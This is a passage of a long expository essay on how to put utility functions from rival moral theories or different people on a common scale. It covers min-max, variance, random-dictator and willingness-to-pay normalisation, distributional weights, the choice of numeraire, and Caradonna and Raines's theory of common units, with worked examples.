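Armstrong considers this a big worry because it means we can't divide the world into relevant and irrelevant variables and model only the relevant ones. But the problem comes from measuring variance over complete policies. MacAskill and colleagues, who favour variance, propose taking the expected variance across the decisions the agent might face. In the example, this is ½ for both functions, whether there is one shade or a hundred.

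### Options that nobody would choose

Options that aren't copies can also cause problems. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes Abdullah, who administers a grant programme and is torn between a version of utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. He receives four applications, the last of which proposes to look for a migraine cure by injecting rats with an enormous number of randomly selected chemicals. The table adds the min-max totals, with equal credence in the two views, before and after the fourth application arrives.

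| Application | All-species view | Humans-only view | Total without rats | Total with rats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 2.00 | 1.14 |
| vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.29 |
| disease eradication | 15 | 9 | 2.40 | 1.11 |
| rat experiments | −50 | 0 | – | −0.71 |

Nobody would fund the rat experiments, but including them as an option widens the all-species range from 10 to 70, and Abdullah switches from eradicating a disease that affects both people and animals to cash transfers for people. The choice also switches under variance normalisation. It doesn't switch under mean-max in this case, because the bad option lowers the average less than it lowers the minimum.

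Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only over the Pareto frontier, the options that can't be improved on for one party without making another worse off. This excludes the rat experiments. It would also exclude holiday C, because D beats it. Without C, the mean-max stakes are 5 and 4.67, and the choice moves from D to B. The repair is sensible, but a second listing of A would stay on the frontier, because neither listing beats the other. The frontier also depends on everyone's preferences, so a change in Vic's tastes can bring C back and alter Uma's stake.

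Impossible outcomes raise the same problem. A commenter on the 2017 post pointed out that someone could rig the result against a moral theory by adding impossible outcomes that are wonderful or dreadful under that theory but nearly neutral under its rival. Armstrong's option set contains only policies the agent can follow, which excludes these outcomes. But it also makes the stake depend on what the agent can do, which causes other problems.

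The commenter also saw an argument on the other side. For a compromise to be efficient, its trade-offs must be fixed before anyone knows which outcomes are impossible, and not revised according to what turns out to be achievable.

### One decision or all of them

Lockhart's min-max rule measures the range separately for each decision. MacAskill and colleagues, borrowing a term from Sen, call this a narrow measurement. A broad measurement uses a single stake for all the decisions an agent might face, averaged over the possible sets of options and weighted by how likely each set is.

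They prove that every narrow method of the kind they consider can lead a decision-maker to make cyclical choices. Their example has three options and three theories, with credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

| | R (0.4) | S (0.3) | T (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose only A and B are available. With two options, the range, the variance and all the other measures of spread depend only on the gap between the options' utilities, and the normalisation makes that gap the same size for every theory. A narrow method can therefore use only which option each theory prefers. We can give the preferred option 1 and the other 0, so an option's total is the combined credence of the theories that prefer it. R and T prefer B to A, so B wins by 0.7 to 0.3. Between B and C, R and S prefer C, which also wins by 0.7 to 0.3. Between C and A, S and T prefer A,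 which wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The decision-maker should therefore take B over A, C over B and A over C.

Measuring each theory's stake once, over all three options, removes the cycle. Every theory then has a range of 2, so the min-max totals are 0.45 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.55 for C, whichever pair is on offer.

The same table shows why Armstrong didn't simply require that adding or removing an option never affect how the others compare. The three theories are the same except that the options are rotated, so if each has equal credence, a rule that ignores labels must rank A, B and C equally. But if C is removed, B beats A by two theories to one. A rule that treats options symmetrically and normalises each theory separately therefore can't meet this requirement, and Armstrong kept only the weaker irrelevance tests. One commenter would rather have given up symmetry, arguing that real strategies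 have an internal structure that shuffling their labels destroys.

MacAskill and colleagues regard the cycles as a reason against narrow measurement, though perhaps not a decisive one. They give more weight to the objection that narrow measurement makes every decision equally important to every theory. A choice about whether to lie may be minor for a utilitarian but grave for a Kantian, who considers truthfulness a strict duty, and narrow measurement cannot represent this difference.

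A case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows how harmful this can be. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The first number in each cell is the value under total utilitarianism, and the second is the value under common-sense morality.

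| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Give to homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny normalises each choice separately, both are ties. With 51% credence in the total view, she would follow it in both, killing one person and giving to reduce extinction risk, which is the worst of the four results by common-sense standards. If she normalises the two choices together, both views have a range of 20, and she lets two people die and gives to reduce extinction risk. She then follows each view in the choice that matters more on that view, and each loses little in the other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the case to argue against a bargaining rule that treats the two choices separately, but it is an equally good objection to normalising each decision separately. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and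 Bargaining*, likewise find it appropriate, over a series of choices, to give priority in each one to the theories that treat it as higher stakes than the rest.

There is a good case for broad measurement, but it is much harder to carry out. Jenny would need to know roughly where killing one person falls in the distribution of all the options she might ever face, according to each theory. MacAskill and colleagues concede that people will often have no idea. They answer that they are describing what makes a choice correct, and that finding a procedure people can follow is a separate question. This doesn't help someone who has to decide. A commenter on Armstrong's 2018 post wanted a scale that could be estimated by sampling, because listing every policy is often infeasible and an adversary could exploit the way the list is drawn up. The commenter thought some kind of variance was probably best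 for this purpose.

Broad measurement also needs probabilities for the option sets. MacAskill and colleagues take these from the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities that person would assign before seeing any evidence. If the probabilities came from current beliefs, the scale would change with every decision and every new piece of evidence. Someone might then choose an option while knowing that choosing it would make them wish they had chosen another. The prior stays fixed, but two people with different priors will normalise the same theories differently. For groups, MacAskill and colleagues accept that everyone must use one set of probabilities. They point out that this is no extra burden, because a group whose members disagree about probabilities already can't have coherent preferences that always respect its members' unanimous preferences.

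### Drawing a dictator by lot

Armstrong's 2019 replacement for the random policy avoids most of these questions about counting. Let π*ᵢ be the policy that is best by party *i*'s utility function, and let the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1. The random dictator policy follows π*ᵢ with probability *w*ᵢ. Party *i*'s stake is what it would pay to replace this lottery with its own control,

*N*ᵢ = E[*u*ᵢ | π*ᵢ] − (*w*₁E[*u*ᵢ | π*₁] + … + *w*ₙE[*u*ᵢ | π*ₙ]),

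and the group maximises the weighted sum of the *u*ᵢ/*N*ᵢ, as before.

With equal weights, the lottery gives Uma and Vic an even chance of A or D. The lottery is worth 5 to each, so both stakes are 5 and the choice is B. Listing A three times changes nothing, since Uma still chooses A when she wins the draw. Adding a dreadful fifth holiday also changes nothing, because no dictator would pick it. In Abdullah's case, the rat experiments have no effect for the same reason. The scale also passes both irrelevance tests.

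One reader worried that a random dictator never chooses an option that is everybody's second choice. Armstrong replied that the random-dictator lottery only sets the scale of the utilities. Suppose each of *n* parties has its own favourite worth 1, all of them value a common second choice at ½, and every other option is worth 0. With equal weights, every party's stake is 1 − 1/*n*, so the stakes don't affect the comparison. The parties' utilities sum to 1 for each favourite and *n*/2 for the compromise, so the compromise wins whenever there are more than two parties.

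Ties cause more difficulty. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the lottery isn't well defined if one party is indifferent between several top options and the others are not. Suppose Uma likes another holiday, F, exactly as much as A, and F is worth 7 to Vic. Vic's stake is 5 if Uma would pick A and 1.5 if she would pick F. With only two people we could break the tie in Vic's favour, but a third person might prefer A.

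Armstrong himself raised a different problem, that the weights count twice. Suppose Uma's weight is 0.9 and Vic's is 0.1. The lottery now yields A nine times in ten, so it is worth 9 to Uma and 1 to Vic, and their stakes are 1 and 9. Uma's weight divided by her stake is 0.9, and Vic's is 0.1/9, or about 0.011. The effective weights are therefore 81 to 1 instead of the intended 9 to 1. Uma's larger weight makes the lottery more favourable to her, which reduces her stake and so scales up her utilities, and the same weight then multiplies those utilities in the sum.

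This matters when a compromise is available. Suppose a new holiday is worth 9.5 to Uma and 9 to Vic. With weights of 9 to 1 in Uma's favour, it beats A by 94.5 to 90, because Vic gains much more than Uma gives up. With weights of 81 to 1, it loses by 778.5 to 810. If ten parties have equal weight and nine of them want A, they have the same effect on the tenth, who wants D.

Armstrong suggested using the square roots of the weights, which are in the ratio 3 to 1 here. If they replace the original weights in both the lottery and the sum, the stakes become 2.5 and 7.5 and the effective weights are 9 to 1, as intended. But with square roots, splitting a function in two increases its total influence. Two slightly different functions with weight 0.45 each have square roots adding up to 1.34, while a single function with weight 0.9 has a square root of 0.95. The two functions keep the larger total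 however similar they become, then suddenly lose influence when they become identical and merge. Another fix would be to draw the dictator with equal chances, but then a party with almost no weight would keep a full share of the lottery until its weight reached exactly zero. Armstrong found that the obvious fixes all had one of these two kinds of jump, and wasn't sure how much the double counting mattered.

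### When to measure, and whose abilities to assume

Random dictator stakes still depend on what the parties know when the stakes are computed. Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, gave an example in a comment on Armstrong's proposal. Suppose there is a 99.9% chance that the universe can support one unit of life and a 0.1% chance that it can support a million units. Controlling every decision is then worth 0.999 + 1,000, or about 1,001, to total utilitarianism, so we divide its utilities by 1,001. Suppose a second theory cares only about local matters and has a stake of 1 in either case. On the common scale, total utilitarianism has about a thousand times as much at stake as the local theory if the universe turns out to be large, and about a thousandth as much if it turns out to be small. One discovery about cosmology therefore determines whether total utilitarianism controls nearly every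 decision or almost none, even though the decision-maker's credence in it hasn't changed.

In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord study theories that rank populations of different sizes. They show that as the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected moral value increasingly favours the total view and the closely related critical-level view, on which an extra life adds value only if it is good enough. This happens even when credence in these views is low. Normalising in advance scales the total view by the average of what it might have at stake, but this can't stop the view from dominating if the universe proves much larger than that average implies.

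The swing has some justification. Before anyone knows the size of the universe, supporters of the total view would gladly trade their influence in a small universe for control of a large one, and supporters of the local theory would accept, since the universe is probably small. But it seems odd to have to honour that imaginary deal once the size is known, by almost ignoring a theory one still finds plausible.

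Armstrong's tentative reply to Dai was to stratify, which means computing a separate stake for each possible size *x*,

*N*ᵢ,ₓ = E[*u*ᵢ | π, *x*] − E[*u*ᵢ | π′, *x*],

where π and π′ are the two policies being compared, and dividing by whichever stake applies. Both theories then have a stake of 1 in a small universe and 1 in a large one. Armstrong saw the flaw at once. The expected value of the stratified utility is not the original expected utility divided by a constant, so the procedure does more than change the unit. Compare a policy that gives total utilitarianism everything it could want in a small universe and nothing in a large one with a policy that gives it nothing in a small universe and half of what it could want in a large one. On the original function these are worth 0.999 and 500. After stratification they are worth 0.999 and 0.0005. Total utilitarianism now favours the wrong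 gamble by its own standards, and a normalisation is supposed to leave such preferences alone.

By contrast, *Synthesising divergent preferences*, another of Armstrong's 2019 posts, sketches how an AI might use the min-max scale to combine one person's conflicting moral preferences. A commenter asked whether the AI would redo the normalisation as knowledge improved. Armstrong answered that the process is "completely time-inconsistent" and so happens once, at a specific time. The commenter objected that we would then almost certainly regret it.

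Armstrong thought any scale based on expected future differences would unavoidably depend on when it is measured. Suppose one utility function will settle at 0 or 1 within the next day, after which nothing can change it by more than one ten-billionth. Another will become 1 if the person performs the same action every day for ten years, and will otherwise stay at 0. Both have a range of 1 today, but in two days the first will have almost no range left, and normalising it then would multiply it by about ten billion. One could measure from some idealised moment in the past, as MacAskill and colleagues in effect do with their fundamental prior, but Armstrong regarded that as just another choice of moment.

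The stake also depends on how much power the agent is assumed to have. The commenter asked whether the best policy means the best a human could realistically manage or the best an agent of unlimited power could. A utilitarian who wants as much pleasure as possible would, with unlimited power, convert the whole universe to producing it, while an ordinary person might hope to direct one eight-billionth of the universe, so the two stakes differ by a factor of eight billion. For a utility function with steeply diminishing returns, they might differ by a factor of only 2 or 100. Assuming unlimited power therefore reduces the utilitarian function's weight relative to such a function by a factor of at least 80 million.

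Armstrong first said that either assumption would work, but later settled on what the person could realistically achieve. The commenter found that strange as well, because an AI would derive different values from two people who were identical except that one was more capable. Armstrong replied that the stake should include the full impact of turning the person from an opponent of a utility function into its servant, and that this impact is huge if the person is about to program an AI. One can picture a yes-or-no choice about whether the AI maximises the function, with the gap between the two outcomes being normalised. This makes the result depend less on the person's talents but more on the AI's abilities, which are no more a part of what the person values.

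The commenter preferred to keep options open and considered a one-off normalisation second best, to be used only under pressure of time or competition. A reader of the 2018 post had proposed something similar: giving each theory a share of the resources now and leaving most of the negotiation until people better understand how to combine values. Sharing resources needs no common scale, but it can waste them. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor, Jane, who is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence. If she divides her savings equally between the theories, one half pays for a fertility programme and the other for contraception, and the two cancel out. Mosquito nets would have been better according to both theories.

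## Measuring the payment in money or another shared good

A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed a scale that needs no list of policies, no nemesis and no random draw, which is to give one dollar the same value for every theory. A theory's stake is then what it gains when its aims receive one more dollar,

*N*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ(*m* + 1) − *u*ᵢ(*m*),

where *m* is the money they already receive. The commenter expected this to produce saner behaviour than min-max, because it doesn't depend on remote possibilities.

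### The value of the next dollar

Armstrong objected that the value of a dollar depends only on the local properties of a utility function, so two functions that are very close can get very different weights. Min-max normalisation uses the function's whole range instead. Suppose that, under one theory, the only thing that matters is building a hospital that costs a million dollars, and half the money is already available. The next dollar achieves nothing by itself, although building the hospital matters a great deal under that theory.

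The proposer had two answers. The first is that returns to money usually diminish, which ties the local value to the global one. If a million more dollars would raise a theory's utility by 100 units, and each dollar adds no more than the one before, the first dollar must add at least 100/1,000,000 = 0.0001. The second answer, which covers the hospital case, is that the money can be gambled. At fair odds, a dollar buys one chance in 500,000 of winning the missing half-million, so if the hospital is worth 100, the dollar is worth 0.0002. But these answers set only a minimum on the dollar's value, because a theory's utility could still rise enormously with the next dollar and hardly at all with the rest.

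The other answer was that most actual decisions concern small changes, so it isn't crazy to base the scale on those changes. This argument is more convincing for someone dividing a salary among charities than for someone facing one momentous choice.

The proposer thought the best argument against the dollar scale came from theories that place almost no value on dollars, because their stakes are close to zero and they therefore get enormous weights. To fix this, the proposer suggested replacing the dollar with a broad basket of resources, such as a small fraction of everything one owns. The proposer also worried less about this kind of excess than about the excesses of min-max, since a theory with nothing to gain from resources presumably won't call for any.

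Sophie's case, in which a lie would save her family of four from a murderer, shows that such a theory can still be very demanding. Suppose that a dollar matters one ten-billionth as much as a lie on her absolutist theory, and that $5,000 can save a life. The lie then costs $10 billion on the absolutist theory and gains $20,000 on her utilitarian theory. With 1% credence in absolutism and 99% in utilitarianism, the expected loss is $100 million and the expected gain is $19,800, so Sophie should tell the truth. The absolutist theory places no demands on how she uses her money. Measuring the payment in a basket of her possessions wouldn't help unless something in the basket had value on that theory.

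### A spiral, and how to stop it

The flaw the proposer conceded is that theories that do care about money lose weight as they become worse off. Suppose a donor divides $100 between two causes, with 60% credence in the theory that favours the first and 40% in the theory that favours the second. Each theory's utility is the natural logarithm of the money its cause receives. If each cause currently gets $50, an extra dollar adds about 1/50 to either theory's utility, so both theories get the same scale and the best split is $60 for the first cause and $40 for the second.

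At that split, however, a dollar is worth about 1/60 to the first theory and 1/40 to the second. Dividing by these values multiplies the first function by 60 and the second by 40. Multiplying by the credences then gives weights of 36 and 16, so the best split is now $69 and $31. The next two rounds give $77 and $23, then $84 and $16, and by the tenth round the second cause gets less than $2. As the second cause receives less, its next dollar is worth more to its theory, so the scale shrinks that theory's utilities further. The proposer therefore gave up the dollar scale for moral uncertainty, but not for value learning, in which an AI tries to infer what a person wants.

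Measuring the stakes only once, at the equal split, prevents the spiral and leads the donor to give $60 to the first cause and $40 to the second. The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a donor with the same credences, torn between global health and future generations, and describes dividing the money 60 to 40 as intuitively appealing. The two approaches give the same split here only because the utility functions are logarithmic. If every dollar were worth the same as the last, the dollar scale would send all $100 to the first cause.

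### Why money favours the rich

Money is a more natural measure for people than for theories, since people pay for things. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) gives the example of a single item that one person values at $100 and another at $50. If we measure utility in dollars, it seems reasonable to give the item to the first person, and the sum of the utilities is what economists call economic surplus. Without the units, we know only that both people want the item, which gives us no basis for choosing between them.

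However, what people would pay depends on how much money they have. Suppose Uma has $10,000 and Vic has $1,000,000, and both have logarithmic utility for money, so doubling their wealth is worth the same to each. They are choosing among the same four holidays as before, A to D, which Uma values at 10, 5, 0 and 0 and Vic at 0, 6, 8 and 10. If each point is worth 0.001 on the logarithmic scale, Uma gains 0.01 from going on A instead of D, and Vic gains 0.01 from going on D instead of A.

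The most Uma would pay for her gain is the amount *p* that leaves her no better off than before,

ln(10,000 − *p*) + 0.01 = ln(10,000),

so *p* = 10,000 × (1 − e^−0.01), or about $99.50. The same calculation for Vic gives about $9,950. He would pay a hundred times as much for an equal gain in utility.

The dollar scale makes this difference affect the decision. A dollar is worth about 1/10,000 to Uma and 1/1,000,000 to Vic, so we multiply her utilities by 10,000 and his by 1,000,000. The totals are 100 for A, 6,050 for B, 8,000 for C and 10,000 for D. Min-max favours the compromise, B, but the dollar scale chooses D, Vic's favourite, because he is rich. The item could go to the wrong person for the same reason. If Vic would pay $100 for it and Uma would pay $50, it is worth about fifty times as much to her as to him.

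### Weights that correct for wealth

The standard correction is to multiply each person's payment by a distributional weight. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) explains the aim. If we know how much more a dollar is worth to a poorer person, we can inflate the dollar figures for poorer people and deflate them for richer ones until a dollar of impact represents the same utility for everyone. The usual formula is

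weight = (income ÷ median income)^−ε,

where ε says how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth calls this elasticity the key parameter of the method. Logarithmic utility corresponds to ε = 1. If we apply the formula to wealth instead of income, Uma's dollars get a hundred times the weight of Vic's, their payments tie, and the choice of holiday returns to B.

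Estimates of ε differ enough to change how Uma's and Vic's amounts compare. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes 1.0 but cites other estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. At 1.3, Uma's dollars would get about 400 times the weight of Vic's, so her $99.50 would count about four times as much as his $9,950. At 1.5, her dollars would get 1,000 times the weight, and her $99.50 would count ten times as much.

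One can also derive weights by asking the public. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) compares two equally expensive policies, one that moves 1,000 people from level 2 to level 3 and another that moves 1,500 people from level 8 to level 9. Respondents' median weights were 100 for the lower step and 50 for the higher one, so the first policy has the higher weighted total, 100,000 against 75,000. Estimated inequality aversion varied somewhat with respondents' income. It was 0.44 in households with incomes below £20,000 and 0.54 in those with £60,000 or more.

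Governments disagree about whether to use such weights. The US Office of Management and Budget specified a set in its 2023 revision of Circular A-4, its guidance on regulatory analysis, but rescinded that revision in February 2025 and returned to the 2003 version (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). In Britain, Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomed stronger encouragement of distributional weighting in the Treasury's new Green Book, and the Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) reviews a method for applying it to transport projects.

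The weights are a problem for anyone seeking a common scale because they already presuppose one. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function* points out that the American weights assume everyone has the same utility function. If Uma is an ascetic with little use for money, a hundredfold weight overstates how much her dollars matter to her, and her income would not reveal the mistake.

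A related approach keeps the dollar scale but measures it at the same level of wealth for everyone. *Quantifying Inefficiency* mentions axioms that justify scaling utilities so that an extra dollar is worth the same to each person at the poverty line. This would give Uma and Vic equal weight, because their logarithmic functions have the same slope at any given level of wealth. It would also stop the donor's spiral, since the reference point would no longer move with the spending. But we would still have to assume that a dollar at the poverty line matters equally to everybody.

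### Paying in something other than money

Perhaps we could avoid the problem by choosing a different numeraire, the good in which we express everyone's gains and losses. Suppose a project would plant four hectares of forest and cost Uma and Vic $100 each. Each hectare is worth $50 to Vic and $5 to Uma.

| Measured in | Vic | Uma | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| dollars | 200 − 100 = 100 | 20 − 100 = −80 | 20 |
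| hectares | 4 − 2 = 2 | 4 − 20 = −16 | −14 |

The project passes when gains and losses are measured in dollars but fails when they are measured in hectares. *The numeraire matters in cost-benefit analysis* (Brekke, 1997) explains why. The less someone values the good used as the unit, the more of it they need to match a given gain or loss, and the more their interests count in the sum. Uma values forest little compared with money, so her loss looks large in hectares. In the same way, measuring in money systematically gives more weight to the people who value money least.

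Johansson (1998), in *Does the choice of numeraire matter in cost-benefit analysis?*, replied that a properly conducted analysis gives the same result in any numeraire. Adding weights to the example shows this. Suppose a dollar is worth ten times as much to Uma as to Vic. The weighted sum in dollars is 100 − 10 × 80 = −700. A hectare is then worth 50 units to each of them, so the sum in hectares is 50 × 2 − 50 × 16, which is also −700. If a dollar is worth the same to both, the sum is 20 either way. But the weights require knowing how much an extra dollar adds to social welfare, which Johansson conceded we can't observe.

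Fleurbaey and Hammitt argue in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?* that adding up willingness to pay without weights is bound to produce non-transitive rankings whatever the numeraire, whether people pay in money or in years of healthy life.

The choice of unit matters just as much for one person with several hypotheses about value. MichaelStJules, a writer on the forum LessWrong, notes that the results can differ radically depending on which unit we hold fixed. Suppose someone thinks a chicken's welfare is equally likely to matter as much as a human's or a thousandth as much. If we fix a human's value at 1 under both hypotheses, a chicken's value averages about 0.5. If we instead fix a chicken's value at 1, a human's value averages about 500, so a chicken is worth about 0.002 of a human.

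### Paying to gain and accepting to lose

A difference in utility is the same size in both directions, so moving from D to A gains Uma 0.01 and moving back loses her 0.01. Payments in money aren't quite symmetrical, even in theory. Uma would want 10,000 × (e^0.01 − 1), or about $100.50, to give up a gain of 0.01 that she already had, which is a dollar more than she would pay to acquire it.

Researchers find much larger gaps in practice. Tunçel and Hammitt analysed 337 experiments in 2014 and found that people demanded on average 3.3 times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it, according to slides hosted by the European Chemicals Agency. The ratio was 1.6 for ordinary private goods, 5.1 for health and safety, and 6.2 for environmental goods.

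Diminishing returns can't plausibly explain this. With logarithmic utility, a ratio of 3.3 arises only if the person would pay 70% of everything they own for the good. Sugden counts such disparities among the systematic inconsistencies found in survey research, where researchers had assumed that preferences were consistent.

A stake measured in money therefore depends on the status quo. If holiday A is already booked, we would ask Uma how much she would accept to give it up. She might name three times what she would have offered to pay to switch to A if D had been booked. Booking A would strengthen her claim even though her preferences between the holidays are the same.

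### Units that are not goods

Caradonna and Raines ask what a common unit would have to be like, and their answer doesn't require a physical good. They define a virtual commodity as a rule that takes any state of society *x* and returns the state φₜ(*x*), which we interpret as *x* with *t* units of some abstract good added. Adding nothing must change nothing, and adding *t* units and then *s* more must be the same as adding them all at once,

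φ₀(*x*) = *x* and φₛ(φₜ(*x*)) = φₛ₊ₜ(*x*).

Any ordinary good fits this definition. So does a proportional increase, φₜ(*x*) = eᵗ*x*, where adding 0.01 units increases everything in *x* by about 1%. The definition does not depend on anyone's preferences, so a virtual commodity can serve as an external unit of measurement.

A virtual commodity is a unit for the utility function *u* if

*u*(φₜ(*x*)) = *u*(*x*) + *t*

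for every state *x* and every feasible amount *t*. Money is not such a unit for Uma or Vic on the logarithmic scale, because a dollar adds less utility as they get richer. A proportional increase in wealth is, since ln(eᵗ*w*) = ln(*w*) + *t*. A rise of about 1% adds 0.01 to Uma's utility and 0.01 to Vic's, whatever they own.

Under Caradonna and Raines's Theorem 1, a virtual commodity can serve as a unit for measuring one person's utility if the person always prefers more of it, and if adding the same amount to two states never reverses the person's preference between them. Each such commodity fixes one utility function, up to an added constant, and every utility function has at least one such unit. Caradonna and Raines start from rankings of outcomes, without gambles, which leave both the shape and the scale of the utility function undetermined. For example, if someone simply prefers more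 money, their utility from an amount *w* could be *w*, measured in dollars, or ln(*w*), measured in proportional increases.

The theorem supports the central idea of *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*. A payment measured in the right commodity is exactly a difference in utility. To find the difference between *x* and a better state *y*, we add units to *x* until the person finds the result as good as *y*. If we can't add enough at once, we switch to an equally good state where we can add more, continue adding, and sum the amounts.

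Caradonna and Raines call people's utilities interpersonally comparable if a single virtual commodity is a unit for all of them. Their Theorem 2 is about a planner who compares differences in these utilities but not their absolute levels. The planner also meets the other demands in Arrow's tradition: the ranking of two states depends only on people's utilities in those states, a state that is better for someone and worse for nobody ranks higher, and it doesn't matter who has which utility. Such a planner must rank states by the plain sum of the utilities, so no weights remain to be found once the unit is chosen. Arrow said in an interview, which Caradonna and Raines quote, that he had "no objection to adding them up if there's something to add."

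### A test for a common unit

Theorem 3 gives a test, based on gradients, for whether a given set of utility functions has a common unit. A utility function's gradient lists how fast utility rises as each component of the state increases. Under a mild regularity condition, the functions have a common unit if and only if, at every state, no linear combination of their gradients with coefficients that add up to 1 equals zero. Equivalently, at every state there is a direction of change that raises everyone's utility at a rate of exactly 1.

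If two people have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), each cares about a different good. Combining the gradients with coefficients *c* and 1 − *c* gives (*c*, 1 − *c*), which is never (0, 0), so the pair passes. Increasing both goods together, in the direction (1, 1), raises both utilities at rate 1. If the gradients are instead (1, 0) and (−1, 0), half of one plus half of the other is (0, 0), so the pair fails. Any change that raises one person's utility lowers the other's, so they have no shared good to pay in.

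| First gradient | Second gradient | Direction that raises both at rate 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | pass |
| (10, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.1, 1) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | none | fail |
| (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | none | fail |

The pair with gradients (1, 0) and (2, 0) fails for a different reason. Both people want the same thing, but the second function has units half the size. Halving the second person's utilities fixes this. When people want different things, the test doesn't detect such differences in scale. If we multiply the first person's utilities by ten, the gradients become (10, 0) and (0, 1), and the pair still passes with a different common unit. Passing the test shows that some unit would justify adding the two functions as they stand, but not that the unit is sensible.

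A common unit also requires that every state allow a change that everyone welcomes. Two selfish people dividing a fixed cake have no common unit if the only possible states are divisions of that cake. If the cake can grow, a larger slice for both might serve as the unit. Jane's two moral theories, total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, would not meet this requirement if births were the only thing at issue, but both favour mosquito nets, so the requirement doesn't rule out a common unit for them.

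### Three ways of combining preferences

Economists have several rules for combining preferences over gambles. Harsanyi's is a weighted sum of expected utilities. Relative utilitarianism, for which Dhillon and Mertens gave axioms in 1999, adds utilities on the min-max scale. The Nash product, best known from bargaining theory, multiplies everyone's gains over a baseline. Caradonna and Raines show that all three are plain sums of comparable utilities and differ only in the common unit.

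Suppose Ann and Bob will receive a joint prize of $0, $50 or $100. On a scale where $0 is worth 0 and $100 is worth 1, $50 is worth 0.9 to Ann, who is cautious, and 0.3 to Bob, who likes risk. They must choose between $50 for certain and a gamble with a 55% chance of $100 and a 45% chance of nothing. The table shows the totals for four units, each of which is a change that both people welcome.

| What one more unit does | $50 for certain | Gamble | Choice |
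|---|---|---|---|
| moves probability from $0 to $100 | 1.20 | 1.10 | $50 |
| moves probability from $0 to $50 | 2.00 | 2.44 | gamble |
| moves probability from $50 to $100 | 9.43 | 6.29 | $50 |
| raises the chance of every prize above $0 in proportion | −1.31 | −1.20 | gamble |

The first three units are shifts of probability, and each gives Harsanyi's sum with different weights. The shift from the worst prize to the best gives relative utilitarianism, and the shift from $0 to $50 makes Bob's utilities count three times as much as Ann's.

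Using the proportional unit ranks options by the Nash product, which multiplies together each person's expected gain over the worst prize. Adding *t* units multiplies the probability of each prize above $0 by eᵗ and takes the added probability from the probability of getting $0. This multiplies each person's expected gain by eᵗ, so its logarithm rises by *t*. The comparable utilities are these logarithms, and adding them ranks options in the same order as multiplying the gains. The gamble scores 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025, so it ranks above the certain $50, which scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

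Caradonna and Raines also prove that in a sufficiently varied group the only other kinds of unit are mixtures of a shift and a proportional increase. An arbitrary transformation of expected utilities would therefore generally leave the group without a common unit. This weakens the long-standing complaint against Harsanyi that it is arbitrary to choose expected utilities over another function that ranks the gambles in the same way.

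### Two tax reforms

Economists often measure welfare by money-metric utility, which is the amount a household would need to spend, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is now. Caradonna and Raines give an example in which adding these amounts across households reverses the ranking of two tax reforms, even though the amounts are all in dollars at the same prices.

Three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2. They spend 20%, 50% and 80% of their incomes, respectively, on the first of two goods and the rest on the second. Each good costs 1. Together the households spend 2.3 on the first good and 1.7 on the second. Reform A raises the price of the first good by 10/23, and reform B raises the price of the second by 10/17. To a first approximation, each reform brings in one unit of revenue.

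If the common unit is a proportional increase in consumption, each household's loss is the price rise times the share of its budget that it spends on the good. The total loss is (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8) × 10/23, or about 0.65, under Reform A and (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2) × 10/17, or about 0.88, under Reform B, so the planner should choose A.

Suppose the planner instead adds money-metric utilities, using reference prices of 2 and 1. The same proportional loss of consumption counts for 1.11 in the first household, 1.33 in the second and 3.33 in the third, mainly because the third has twice the income. That household buys mostly the first good, so taxing it looks worse. The summed losses are 1.55 for A and 1.31 for B, so the planner chooses B.

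Caradonna and Raines call the money-metric sum incoherent because it fails their test. When a household consumes one unit of each good, the three gradients are (2/3, 4/3), (4/3, 4/3) and (2, 1). Six times the first, minus nine times the second, plus four times the third is zero, but the coefficients 6, −9 and 4 add up to 1. So no common unit can justify adding these three functions, even though each is in dollars.

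This doesn't show that A is the better reform, because the households also have other common units. For example, we can rescale their utilities so that adding *t* to the square root of the quantity of the second good raises each household's utility by *t*. This unit also satisfies the definition, but it favours B.

| Measure | Loss from A | Loss from B | Choice | Common unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
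| proportional increase in consumption | 0.65 | 0.88 | A | yes |
| money at reference prices | 1.55 | 1.31 | B | no |
| square root of the second good | 0.75 | 0.66 | B | yes |

The test allows even the square root of one good as a unit, though nobody would propose that as a measure of welfare. Caradonna and Raines accept that economic or ethical considerations have to decide between units when several are available. They claim only that a planner can consistently treat comparable utilities as being on one scale, not that these utilities reflect how people actually feel. Willingness to pay therefore gives Armstrong's method a sound way to measure stakes once someone has chosen a common unit. To defend reform A, the planner still has to argue that 1% more consumption matters as much to the household with an income of 2 as to the households with an income of 1. This is the same assumption as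 setting ε to 1 in the distributional weights.

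## Setting the scale when the parties differ in power

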